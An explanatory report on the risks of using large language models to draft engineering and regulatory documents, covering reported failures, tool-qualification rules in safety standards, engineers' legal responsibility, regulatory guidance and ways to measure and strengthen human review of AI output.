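Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, concludes from this in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that an agency should generate only as much text as its staff can properly evaluate. It should also avoid using LLMs for tasks where checking the answer takes as much effort as working it out. For example, a lawyer can easily check whether a rule fits one named court case, but confirming that it fits every relevant case means doing the research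 again. Ascher still sees many good uses for LLMs, including summarising literature and arguing against a proposal.

### Evidence of pressure in the other cases

In the documents and reports discussed here, no official at Deloitte, Amazon or the Department of Energy makes a statement as blunt as Zerzan's. The evidence only partly supports the claim that people in a hurry caused the failures.

In its letter, Deloitte gives efficiency as one reason for using AI and doesn't mention a deadline. HRD says employees under deadline pressure often use AI for unapproved tasks, but offers no evidence that this happened on the welfare report. Deloitte's staff carried out a review, but nobody outside the firm knows how long they had to do it.

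Several Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents to handle each day (*Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*). Fortune also describes the company as pushing its engineers to adopt AI tools. There is evidence that a second approval was missing in December, but these reports don't establish that someone waived it to save time. The engineer may instead have had permissions that nobody had reviewed.

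In nuclear licensing, the pressure to go faster comes partly from the government. According to the AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence*, presidential executive orders required the NRC to set shorter licensing timelines. Shorter timelines give applicants a reason to draft faster and may give the regulator less time to read what they submit. But the NRC can also shorten timelines by cutting waiting time while keeping review time the same, so judging the effect on checking requires evidence such as hours of review per application before and after the change.

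Review records from the software company that He and colleagues studied show that human checking declined during a push for speed, although the growth of automated review may explain part of the drop. None of the four cases in this section includes comparable numbers.

### What case reports cannot show

Deloitte's experience shows that staff can miss invented references even after training and a required review. It doesn't show how often such reviews fail, because nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports Deloitte delivered without trouble. One bad report in 20 would be alarming, but one in 20,000 might be better than people manage without AI.

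The same gap makes it hard to interpret Amazon's "trend of incidents". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company makes 10,000 changes in a month, 8,000 of them with AI, and has ten outages. If eight of the outages follow AI-assisted changes, most outages involve AI, but the rate is one per 1,000 changes with or without it. The outages would suggest that AI adds risk only if the rate were higher for AI-assisted changes, after allowing for differences in how difficult or important the changes were. Amazon could probably make that comparison from its own records, but a journalist can't make it from a leaked memo.

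Errors that nobody detects are missing altogether. The number of reported cases depends on two things:

reported cases = errors that escape review × share that outsiders notice and report

A single reported case suggests that about ten errors escaped review if outsiders notice one in ten, or about 100 if they notice one in 100. A rise in reports could mean that AI is producing more errors, or that journalists have started looking for them.

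The share of errors that outsiders notice also varies with the type of error. Deloitte's references were in a public report, so any reader could look them up, and the woman cited as the author of a non-existent book could confirm that she had not written it. Outsiders can't check a confidential safety case this way. If an LLM puts an old 10 bar limit into the controller's file and the reviewer accepts it, the error may not appear in any report until the pressure reaches 9.5 bar and the valve stays shut.

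News coverage also distorts how these failures are seen, because editors prefer stories about AI to stories about access settings. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times' report on Kiro had been the top story on the technology news site Techmeme for seven hours when Amazon published its rebuttal. Yet the newspaper noted that neither incident was nearly as severe as a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025, which took many companies' services, including ChatGPT, offline.

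## Who is responsible, and what the standards require

Long before LLMs, engineers relied on software tools that could contain errors. A compiler, which turns source code into an executable program, can introduce a fault, and a test tool can fail to reveal one. Safety standards therefore contain rules for tools as well as for products.

Under those rules, according to *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021), the company that uses a tool is fully responsible for qualifying it, though the supplier can help with a kit of test reports, instructions and lists of error messages. Qualifying a tool means showing that it can be trusted for a task whose output nobody will fully check. Qualification covers one specific application, so a team can't assume that a tool qualified for one job is fit for another.

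### How safety standards treat tools

The standard for flight software is DO-178C. If a team uses a tool to skip, shorten or automate a step that DO-178C requires, it must qualify the tool unless someone verifies the tool's output. A companion document, DO-330, lists what the team has to show at each of five levels. The strictest level is for tools that could insert an error into the most critical flight software. A tool that could only fail to detect an error gets the lightest level, or the next one up if the team also uses its results to justify dropping other checks on critical software.

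The standards would place much heavier requirements on an LLM that writes flight code than on one that writes tests. Test tools still need scrutiny because an undetected failure in the tool can hide errors in the product, as *Industrial-Strength Model-Based Testing* (2013) points out.

IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety electronics and software, classifies tools by how their output could affect the program. The highest class includes compilers, which can put a fault directly into the program. Test tools are in the middle class because they can miss a fault but not create one. The lowest class is for tools whose output cannot reach the program, and the standard's examples include text editors and requirements tools that generate no code.

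This lowest class fits LLMs badly. An LLM that drafts requirement R-12 for the pressure controller looks like a requirements tool, but a wrong limit in R-12 would end up in the program if nobody caught it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 was written for tools that store and arrange an engineer's requirements, while an LLM can supply the limit itself. A careful team would treat the LLM as a tool that can introduce faults, despite the example in the standard.

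All three standards, including ISO 26262 for cars, give teams a similar choice between checking everything a tool produces and gathering evidence that the tool is reliable enough for its output to go unchecked. None of the three is a law by itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as one way to meet its binding rules, and an applicant who prefers another way must persuade the agency that it works. Carmakers and factory owners often make the other two standards binding through contracts.

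### A worked example with ISO 26262

Part 8 of ISO 26262 requires the team to assess each use of a tool. The tool impact class (TI) records whether a malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related part of the car or let one go undetected. If it could, the tool error detection class (TD) rates how likely the team is to prevent or catch the malfunction. Together, the two classes determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

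| | High confidence of catching the error (TD1) | Medium confidence (TD2) | Low or unknown confidence (TD3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool cannot introduce or miss an error (TI1) | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| Tool can introduce or miss an error (TI2) | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. The team has to qualify a tool at TCL2 or TCL3, and the recommended methods become more demanding as the possible harm increases.

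Suppose an electric car has this requirement: "The battery controller shall disconnect the battery within 200 milliseconds of any cell reaching 60 °C." An LLM writes 200 tests for this and related requirements. If a test wrongly uses 65 °C as the threshold, a faulty controller could pass. Because the tool can miss an error in this way, its impact class is TI2 regardless of how the team works.

In the first version of the project, an engineer compares every test with its requirement before anyone runs it. The engineer also checks that every requirement has enough tests, since reading each test separately would not reveal a missing one. The team argues that this review would almost certainly catch a bad test, so it claims TD1. The result is TCL1, so the LLM needs no qualification.

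In the second version, nobody reviews the tests. The team has no good reason to expect it would notice the wrong temperature, so the class is TD3 and the result is TCL3. If later tests on a complete car would probably catch some of the mistakes, the team might argue for TD2 and TCL2, but it would have to explain which mistakes those tests would catch and how.

ISO 26262 offers four ways to qualify a tool at TCL3. The team can point to a record of successful use, assess how the supplier developed the tool, validate the tool by testing it, or use a tool developed to a safety standard. For the two most dangerous classes of failure, the standard favours the last two methods. A general-purpose LLM is unlikely to have been developed to a safety standard, so the team would probably have to validate it. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes validating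 a conventional verification tool by treating it as a black box and running it on test cases to show that it detected violations accurately.

Both versions of the project use the same LLM. Only the review moves it from TCL3 to TCL1, so the safety argument depends on the review being effective. Suppose (with invented numbers) that eight of the 200 generated tests have a wrong expected result. If reviewers catch 95% of them, an average of 0.4 bad tests remain, compared with four if they catch half. The paperwork could look identical in both cases, with TD1, TCL1 and a signature beside every test.

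ISO 26262 doesn't define "high" confidence as a percentage. The team has to justify its choice, and an assessor can challenge it. A team that writes only "an engineer reviews all output" has described a procedure without showing that it works, and experiments on people using AI assistants give reason to doubt that it always will. The team could better support TD1 with a trial in which someone plants wrong tests among the generated ones and counts how many the reviewers find.

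### Why an LLM is hard to qualify

If validation is the most realistic route, the team has to decide how many correct answers are enough. If an LLM gets each test wrong with probability p, the chance that n independent tests are all correct is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that the tool's error rate is below 1%, the team needs about 299 tests in a row without a mistake, because a tool with a 1% error rate would manage that less than 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). For an error rate below 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000.

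Somebody also has to check all those answers by hand. The battery project needs only 200 tests, so reviewing them directly would be less work than qualifying the LLM to the 1% level. Qualification could save work for a company that generates tens of thousands of similar tests, as long as the evidence stays valid.

An LLM's varying output makes that harder. A conventional tool normally gives the same result for the same input, so an answer that is correct in the trial will be correct again later. With an LLM, the team can only estimate how often the answers will be right. Otten and colleagues also describe "prompt brittleness", in which small changes to a prompt can cause large changes in the output. A trial in which every requirement was worded "within 200 milliseconds" may therefore poorly predict how the LLM handles requirements worded "in no more than 0.2 seconds".

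This variation matters much less if engineers check the output. Once they approve and store a test, it stays the same even if the model would later generate a different one.

Validation may also no longer hold after a supplier updates its tool. A company that validated PTC's test assistant before PTC added GPT-5 could not assume that the 299 correct tests still counted after the switch. It could keep the old version if the supplier allowed that, but would then miss improvements and might eventually lose support.

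The hardest problem is the lack of a specification. Designers can test a compiler against the definition of its programming language, but no comparable document defines the right set of tests for the battery requirement, and two good engineers could write different sets. Even the lightest level of DO-330 expects the user to state what the tool must do and show that it does it. "The tool shall generate adequate tests" would not meet that expectation, because nobody could verify it.

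Public benchmarks are not a good substitute. Otten and colleagues note that most don't match specific engineering tasks, and that scores can vary widely with the wording of the prompt. They add that LLMs give little insight into how they reach an answer. If a compiler makes a mistake, its developers can usually find the faulty rule and work out which other programs it affects, but a team that finds a wrong temperature in one generated test has no similar way to find any other errors.

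An LLM is easier to specify and test when its task is narrow. A team could reasonably do both for an LLM that only converts approved test steps into a fixed format, and an ordinary program could check every result. For open-ended drafting, the standards leave teams little choice but to have people verify the output.

### The engineer's personal responsibility

When a company relies on people to verify the output, one of them usually has to sign for it. In the United States, a licensed engineer who signs or seals a document must have been in "responsible charge" of the work. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers, quotes a model law that defines this as direct control and personal supervision. The engineer has to be actively engaged "from conception to completion", and reading a finished document without having taken part in its development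 is not enough.

That standard is hard to meet with AI drafts, because an LLM can produce a finished document before the engineer has made any decisions. NSPE's ethics board considered this problem in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. The case is about an experienced environmental engineer who is less confident as a writer. A mentor, now retired, used to review the engineer's drafts. Without that help, the engineer used AI for a report on a groundwater contaminant and for the design of changes to groundwater infrastructure.

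The engineer checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, but gave the design only a cursory review. The client then found misaligned dimensions in the design, which also lacked safety features that local regulations required.

The board decided that using AI was acceptable in both jobs, but the engineer had acted unethically by sealing the design without maintaining responsible charge. It compares the tool to an intern and wants AI work to get at least as much scrutiny as human work. The engineer should set the constraints in advance, challenge the recommendations and understand the result before accepting it.

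Even the well-checked report was only partly ethical. The engineer had uploaded the client's information to an open AI service without permission, which the board considered equivalent to making it public. The report also lacked citations to technical authorities. A systems engineer who pastes a customer's unpublished specification into a public chatbot would face the same objection about disclosure, however carefully they checked the answer.

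The ruling is less clear about whether the engineer had to tell the client about using AI. In its discussion, the board argues that AI shaped the documents so much that its use warranted disclosure. But it concludes that the engineer had no professional or ethical duty to disclose it unless the contract required it, although openness is preferable when AI plays a large part. An engineering company that wants certainty can settle the matter in the contract.

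The board also leaves some doubt about how early the engineer must get involved. It accepted that the report was under the engineer's direction and control, although the AI wrote the first draft and most of the checking came afterwards. The engineer had supplied the information and refined the prompts, and was competent to judge the result. An engineer who receives an LLM's safety argument from a colleague and reads it once before signing has a much weaker claim to responsible charge.

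State licensing rules are law, unlike a professional society's ethics rulings. *Ethics Program 2026* (2026), a training presentation from North Carolina's transportation department, summarises that state's rule. Licensed engineers must have full professional knowledge of the work they certify, and the authority to change or reject it as it develops. They must also be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. An engineer who certified the steam-vessel controller's design would have to be able to explain why the valve has 120 milliseconds to open, and could not just say that the assistant suggested it.

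The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, the state's licensing board, states in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) that engineers keep complete responsibility however much they use AI. They should also keep detailed records, including the AI system's inputs and outputs, to demonstrate responsible charge, which a signature alone would not do.

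Canadian engineers have similar duties when they delegate work to another engineering firm but keep liability for the design. Construction Canada's *Engineering Associations have Processes for Delegated Design* reports that they must supervise the work, stay actively involved in the decisions and document their reviews. These rules don't mention AI, but engineers have even more reason to stay involved when they delegate to an LLM. It can generate an explanation for its choices, but unlike the other firm's engineers, it can't be held responsible if the explanation is wrong.

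Many systems engineers do not need a professional license, because US states commonly exempt engineers who work on their employer's own products. For them, responsible charge is a good professional standard but often not a personal legal duty. The company is still accountable to its customers and to any regulator that approves the product.

### Aviation regulators

Aviation authorities have so far concentrated on AI that runs in aircraft or supports flight operations. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* creates no new obligations. It advises against describing AI as if it were a person, because that blurs who is responsible for safety. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) released detailed guidance on trustworthy AI for comment in November 2025.

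An LLM that drafts test procedures differs from AI that runs on an aircraft. Until an authority gives more specific instructions, the safest approach is to follow the existing rule for tools, which is to verify the draft or qualify the tool. An applicant who uses AI must still provide all the evidence that DO-178C requires.

### Regulators of medicines and medical devices

Regulators of medicines and medical devices have dealt more directly with AI-written documents. In February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software*, which covers software that manufacturers use to make medical devices or manage their quality, and explicitly includes AI tools. Manufacturers must validate such software, but the guidance is not binding and they may choose another way to meet that duty.

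The FDA wants the amount of checking to match the risk of each function. A function is high-risk if its failure could foreseeably cause a quality problem that compromises safety. Two examples of software that automatically orders materials and delivers them to the production line show how a human check changes the result, much as it does in ISO 26262.

| | Who checks the materials before use | Risk to the process |
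|---|---|---|
| First system | A qualified person | Intermediate |
| Second system | The software | High |

In the first system, the qualified person should reject a wrong delivery before it gets into a device. As with the battery tests, this works only if the person actually checks the delivery.

Another example in the guidance is less convincing when applied to AI-generated tests. It describes a function that turns a user's actions into scripts for testing later changes to production software. The FDA rates this function as low-risk because it runs in a separate test environment and a failure would only disrupt or delay updates. But a generated script might pass a faulty update, which would then reach production. A manufacturer whose scripts are the main check on a safety-related function should consider that possibility before adopting the low rating.

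The FDA has also enforced binding rules against a company that relied on AI. Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs, told inspectors in October 2025 that it had used AI agents to create product specifications, procedures and production records. In its warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the FDA treated the failure to review those documents as a violation of its existing manufacturing rules. If the company resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any AI output it uses for this work.

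The company had also distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process. When inspectors pointed this out, it replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because, in the words of the FDA's letter, the AI agent "never told you it was required". A reviewer needed to know the regulations well enough to notice that process validation was missing, since proofreading the generated procedures would not have revealed the omission.

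Purolea is an extreme case because inspectors also found insects and filth in the factory, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. The letter therefore reveals little about how the FDA would treat a competent manufacturer that reviews AI drafts but misses an error. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) asks how much review is required. If a more reliable tool justified less review, companies would have a reason to validate their tools. Without a clear answer, quality staff who could be held responsible have little reason to check less.

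### The European draft on AI in medicine manufacturing

European regulators have proposed a much stricter rule. From July to October 2025, the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of inspection authorities, consulted on an addition to their good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines. Under the draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, generative AI and LLMs "should not be used in critical GMP applications", which are those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

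The draft would allow only models that are frozen after training and give identical outputs for identical inputs. It would also require a company to test a model on data that was not used to develop it, and a buyer of a commercial LLM could seldom prove that its test data met this condition. LLMs could still help with less critical work if qualified people were responsible for making sure the output was suitable.

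The ban on LLMs in critical work may not remain in the final version of Annex 22. At a February 2026 meeting recorded by the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026), industry representatives asked for LLMs to be allowed in such work under a strong risk-based framework. The agency held a workshop on possible safeguards that summer. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists questions for the experts, including whether human oversight is sufficient and whether some critical decisions should remain off limits whatever the safeguards. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication in early 2027. Until then, Annex 22 is a non-binding draft. The final version will also matter outside Europe, because manufacturers exporting to the EU are expected to meet its manufacturing rules wherever they operate (PharmTech, 2026).

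The draft's treatment of human reviewers could be useful in other industries whatever happens to the ban. If a company tests a permitted model less because a person makes the final decision, it must describe that person's responsibility and monitor their training and consistency "like any other manual process". It must also keep records, and may have to review every output. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company needs to know how well people did the job. ISO 26262 lets a team claim TD1 based on a review, but these clauses would require evidence about the reviewers.

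Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* gives an example of what that monitoring could reveal. Its author, the consultant Sachin Bhandari, advised a drug company whose AI tool proposed a risk rating for each manufacturing problem. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. The company noticed only after comparing several months of ratings that none of the problems at one site had been rated high-risk.

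The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. When reports didn't contain words such as "sterile", the tool rated the problems low or medium, although some should have been rated high. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site that was not in its training data.

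## Keeping engineers' judgement in the process

The drug company's quality team could reject any of the AI tool's risk ratings, but it approved them all. Giving people the final decision did not ensure that they used their judgement. Researchers and engineers have proposed several ways to do better, but most of the evidence comes from outside systems engineering.

| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
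| Set controls by the LLM's autonomy and impact | Two worked examples, no trial |
| Split the LLM's work into small steps with automatic checks | One measured step, on two public documents |
| Let the engineer answer first and the AI criticise | An experiment with doctors, without a control group |
| Give every number a source or calculation | Experiments on factual and medical questions, with mixed results |
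| Take requirements and tests from separate sources | Experiments on small programs |
| Match review effort to the consequences | Old evidence on reading speed, none on AI drafts |
| Have novices learn without AI first | Short experiments only |
| Plant errors to measure reviewers | Long used on software, with known weaknesses |

### The LLM Risk Assessment Framework

In February 2026 Otten and colleagues proposed a framework for deciding how much control each use of an LLM needs. A team first rates how independently the LLM works, on a scale modelled on the levels of automated driving.

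| Level | What the LLM does | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Assisted | Improves material the engineer supplies | Keeps full control |
| 1, Guided | Suggests changes or alternatives | Approves each one before it takes effect |
| 2, Supervised | Completes whole tasks, such as a set of requirements | Monitors and steps in when necessary |
| 3, Fully Automated | Produces output that goes straight into use | Nothing |

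The team then rates the impact of a wrong output. Low impact means the consequences are minimal or reversible. Medium impact means mistakes can spread into later steps and affect cost, performance, safety or quality. High impact means the LLM directly influences the system's design or behaviour, or uses sensitive or compliance data, so a mistake could have severe consequences.

Together, the two ratings give one of four risk classes. A minimal-risk use needs only normal quality management and a person to check that the output is plausible. For low risk, Otten and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring. Medium risk calls for explicit validation before the team adopts the tool, and a person to confirm the output. High risk calls for comprehensive validation, a fallback and an assurance process similar to a safety case. Here are three tasks from the pressure controller:

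| Task | Autonomy | Impact | Risk class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformat the parts list for a manual | Assisted | Low | Minimal |
| Check the wording of R-12 and suggest a rewrite | Guided | Medium | Low |
| Change the limit in R-12 and its tests without approval | Fully Automated | High | High |

The second task matches an example in the paper, a requirements checker. Generating a test such as T-31 is harder to classify. Otten and colleagues list deriving test cases as a medium-risk use, but they also describe uses that directly affect verification results as high-risk. T-31 determines whether the controller passes R-12, so two careful teams could choose different risk classes.

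The low rating for the requirements checker depends on the engineer. Otten and colleagues expect that "potential deviations are detected immediately" because the user must approve every change. Experiments on people using AI give little support for this expectation. Approval also covers only the changes the tool suggests, so an outdated limit of 10 bar stays in R-12 if the checker misses it.

The way engineers use a tool can also change its real level of autonomy. An engineer who approves 200 rewrites in ten minutes spends three seconds on each, so a Guided tool is in practice close to Fully Automated. The reviewer's knowledge matters too. In the paper's other example, people without legal training ask an LLM whether a law applies to their situation. Otten and colleagues classify this use as Fully Automated and high-risk because the users cannot verify the answer, and suggest that a legal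 expert may need to check it. By the same reasoning, approval of a pressure limit by someone who knows nothing about steam vessels shouldn't count as oversight.

The framework also omits how often people use the tool. It relates impact to severity and autonomy to controllability, two factors from established safety standards. It interprets the third factor, exposure, as the scale of LLM use, but doesn't include it in the classification. Ten rewrites and 10,000 rewrites therefore get the same class, although 10,000 would let through about a thousand times as many errors at the same error rate.

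Otten and colleagues acknowledge that the framework needs validation and cannot yet measure how mature an LLM application is. It is still useful because it requires a team to list every use of an LLM and name the person who can stop a bad output. A stricter version would let a team lower the risk class on the basis of human review only after measuring how many errors its reviewers catch.

### Splitting the work into steps that software can check

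Another approach is to reduce the number of errors that reach the reviewer. *Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering* (Cheng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow developed at the University of Oldenburg and the car-parts supplier Denso. It first finds what has changed when a customer sends a new version of a specification, which may run to hundreds of pages.

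The team began by having an LLM do everything in one call. It had to summarise a section of the new version, find the matching sections in the old one and list the changes. The LLM invented content and skipped instructions, and larger models reduced these problems without eliminating them. The team then split the job into steps:

1. A program divides both documents into sections and stores them.
2. The LLM summarises each new section, without paraphrasing.
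3. The LLM identifies the old sections on the same subject and returns only their section numbers. An ordinary program fetches the text, so the LLM cannot alter it.
4. The LLM compares the texts and lists each change with exact quotations from both versions. Engineers can have it look for one kind of change at a time, such as a new number or a "may" that has become a "shall".

Ordinary programs check the results. After step 3, a program compares the wording of the new section with that of each matched old section and of some old sections picked at random. A correct match should normally be more similar than the random ones, so the program raises a warning if a random section is more similar in at least 30% of these comparisons. After step 4, if the LLM has listed something as new, a program searches the old section for similar text. These checks can miss wrong answers, but a failed check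 gives an engineer a good reason to look.

Denso's documents are confidential, so the researchers tested step 3 on versions 3.1 and 4.0 of Automotive SPICE, a public standard for assessing development processes in the car industry. Each version has around 150 pages. Working section by section found far more of the correct matches than the single call. Combining the answers of three fairly small open models raised recall to 0.79. Removing matches that failed the similarity check then raised precision to 0.87 but lowered recall slightly.

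A recall of 0.79 means the models missed about one in five of the matches on the engineers' list. The figure covers only the search for matching sections. Cheng, Liao and colleagues give no recall for the changes themselves, which engineers most need to know when deciding how much to reread. They report that the workflow has made reviews of changed requirements substantially faster in industrial use, but give no figures. A larger current model might do better with whole documents than the small models in this test.

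The procedure starts from the sections of the new version, so the LLM may miss a section that the customer has deleted entirely. An ordinary program could list every old section that was not matched to a new one, and an engineer could check that list.

The next stage updates the design in SysML v2, a language for describing systems in a form that software can check. The LLM makes one small change for each changed requirement. A compiler then checks the syntax, and other programs look for design faults such as two outputs feeding the same input. Even after a design had passed these checks, the LLM sometimes damaged it while writing the final file, for example by replacing a double colon with a full stop. The workflow therefore keeps the last version that passed and returns to it if the final file fails.

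Tests come from the same model. The workflow ties each quantity in a requirement to a port (a connection point in the design), a state or another named property. For the controller, "vessel pressure" would refer to the sensor's output port and "open" to a state of the valve. When the limit drops from 10 bar to 9, the new tests vary the pressure around 9 bar and keep other conditions fixed. An engineer can trace each test to the change that prompted it and to the part of the design it checks.

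The study demonstrates this with an automatic emergency brake but does not measure how many faults the tests find. Tying a test to the right port would prevent some bad trace links, but it would not reveal that the requirement refers to absolute pressure while the sensor reports gauge pressure, unless the model records the difference. The researchers accept that engineers in each field still have to design their own checks.

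### Letting the engineer answer first

Engineers can also write their own version before asking the AI to criticise it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this order with 46 doctors answering multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. Each doctor answered, then saw an answer and sources from a tool running Llama 4 Scout, and could change their mind.

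| First answer | Final answer correct | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong | 110 | 105 |

The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and they corrected almost five errors for each correct answer they abandoned. But answering first did not fully protect them from bad advice. When their first answer was right and the tool was wrong, they kept their answer only 64.6% of the time.

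The experiment had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it cannot show that the order helped. It also had no group of doctors who took a second look without AI, and a second look alone might have corrected some errors. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) outlines a better design for a planned trial with scientific reviewers. The reviewers will lock in their own review, then either receive AI feedback or continue alone for the same time. The researchers will count harmful changes of mind as well as the major problems found.

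Engineers have other reasons to try drafting first and consulting the AI afterwards. In an earlier experiment, developers who started from an AI review stayed near the places it had flagged. Broccia and colleagues' students seemed to learn more when they began without ChatGPT, although that result has other possible explanations. An independent first version also leaves a record, so if an engineer changes "9 bar" to "10 bar" after reading the AI's comments, a colleague can ask why.

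This approach gives up most of the time AI could save, because the engineer still has to write the draft. That is probably worthwhile for the few requirements that keep the vessel from bursting, but not for the whole operating manual.

### Giving every number a source or calculation

The Bulldog vehicle's $383 million price would have been harder to accept if the draft had been required to show the calculation. A team could require a calculation or source for every number in a document. In R-12, the team would cite the inspector's dated letter for the pressure limit and support the 200 milliseconds with an analysis of how quickly the pressure can rise.

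Sources help only moderately if readers can ignore them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard factual questions with prepared answers from 2024 models. They varied whether an answer included an explanation, links to sources, or both.

| What came with the wrong answer | People who agreed with it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% |
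| Explanation only | 82.8% |
| Sources only | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% |

The sources were real and mostly accurate, yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Participants answered correctly 60.1% of the time when they opened a source and 49.2% of the time when they did not. This difference may arise because more careful people were more likely to open sources.

The explanations made people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. This is a problem for Otten and colleagues' recommendation to use explainable AI as a safeguard for riskier uses. An LLM's explanation is also generated text and may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

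A source can also make a wrong answer more convincing. When the tool in Chanda and colleagues' experiment was wrong, doctors kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support in its sources, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source supported the wrong answer. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign the supporting sources, so the wrong answers in the second group may have been more plausible anyway. But an engineer could make the same mistake after following a link to a real pressure table for a different vessel.

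A useful rule would therefore require a named person to open the source and confirm that it applies to this product. Software can do some of the checking of calculations by rerunning them and comparing related figures, which would have flagged a fleet that cost less than one vehicle. People are less dependable at noticing such inconsistencies. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 69.7% of people still agreed with the answer when a wrong explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent.

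### Separating sources, weighing consequences and training novices

Many organisations already have different people write the requirements and the tests. A fresh LLM session can partly replace the second person, but the tester also needs a separate source so that both don't misread "8.0 bar" in the same way.

Reviewers can also spend more time where an error would do more harm. Suppose they have 40 hours for 200 requirements, 20 of which affect safety. If they divide the time equally, they have 12 minutes for each requirement. If they spend an hour on each safety requirement, they still have almost seven minutes for each of the others. Somebody could wrongly classify a requirement as minor, so a second person should check the classification.

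Older research on software inspection shows why the extra time matters. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) reports that inspectors can properly read only 100 to 200 lines of code an hour and find far fewer errors at higher speeds. A careful team inspection usually finds 60% to 80% of all errors, compared with 40% to 60% for one engineer. Nobody has established similar limits for AI-drafted requirements, but a team that doubles its reading speed will probably miss more errors.

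In an interview with EEWorld, Brian Neff, an engineer at the instrument maker Liquid Instruments, compares supervising AI to supervising a new engineer, who is watched closely at first and less closely after showing good judgement. As with tool qualification, an AI model's track record no longer counts if the supplier replaces the model.

Neff advises people new to AI to begin with a problem they have already solved. He asked his company's tool to build a data buffer he had designed himself, so he could judge the result. He says the tool raised questions he had not considered and found extra ways to test the design. This is one anecdote from a company that sells the tool, but a team could easily try the method.

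For junior engineers, he recommends the questions a technical director would ask about a test plan: why run this test, which requirement does it verify, and what would happen without it? An engineer who can't answer them for T-31 isn't ready to approve a generated version. Writing a few requirements and tests without AI first would give novices some basis for their answers. Shen and Tamkin's experiment, in which people learned less about a programming library when they used AI, supports that approach. No study has followed new systems engineers long enough to show how much practice without AI they need.

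### Measuring review with planted errors

None of these arrangements tells a team how many errors its reviewers miss. One way to estimate this is to plant known errors in a document before review, a method that Harlan Mills developed for software in 1972. Suppose someone plants 20 errors in the controller's specification. The reviewers catch 15 of them, or 75%, and also find 30 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate:

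estimated real errors = real errors found × planted errors / planted errors found = 30 × 20 / 15 = 40

About 10 real errors would then remain, but this estimate is rough because it relies on only 20 planted errors. If a reviewer catches 15 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate is about 51% to 91%. The total number of real errors could therefore be between 33 and 59, leaving between 3 and 29 undetected.

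Planting more errors would narrow that range, but the calculation still works only if planted and real errors are equally hard to find, a condition that *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out. People tend to plant errors that are simple to describe, such as a wrong digit, and may not think of the kinds that occur naturally.

Aurigemma and Panko gave students spreadsheets containing other students' real mistakes instead of planted ones. The students found 69% of the slips made while entering a correct plan, but only 48% of the errors in the plan itself, which were much more common. Suppose these detection rates apply to a team that plants only slips, while the AI's errors are mostly wrong plans. If reviewers find 30 real errors, the team will estimate a total of about 43 and expect 13 to remain, when the true total is about 62 and 32 remain.

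Fluent AI errors could widen this gap. When someone changes "10 bar" to "12 bar" in a finished specification, the surrounding text still gives the limit as 10 bar, and the contradiction may reveal the error. An LLM that generates the wrong limit can also generate a rationale and a test that agree with it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, contradictions helped some people reject wrong answers, but a consistent AI draft doesn't provide that clue.

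Results on planted errors sometimes carry over to real ones. Overall, the students found 56% of the real errors, within the 50% to 80% range usual in experiments with planted errors. But two automatic spreadsheet checkers did much worse than such experiments had suggested, usefully flagging real errors in only five of 970 opportunities. A tool's score on planted errors may therefore be an even less reliable guide to its performance on real ones than a person's score is.

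How well AI reviewers do in tests depends heavily on which errors they are given. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The AI models caught the errors in his first version so easily that he had to make harder ones, partly by deleting important information. The best system, GPT-5.5, then caught 71 of the 100, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were deletions. Litvak does not know how closely his errors resemble those in real papers.

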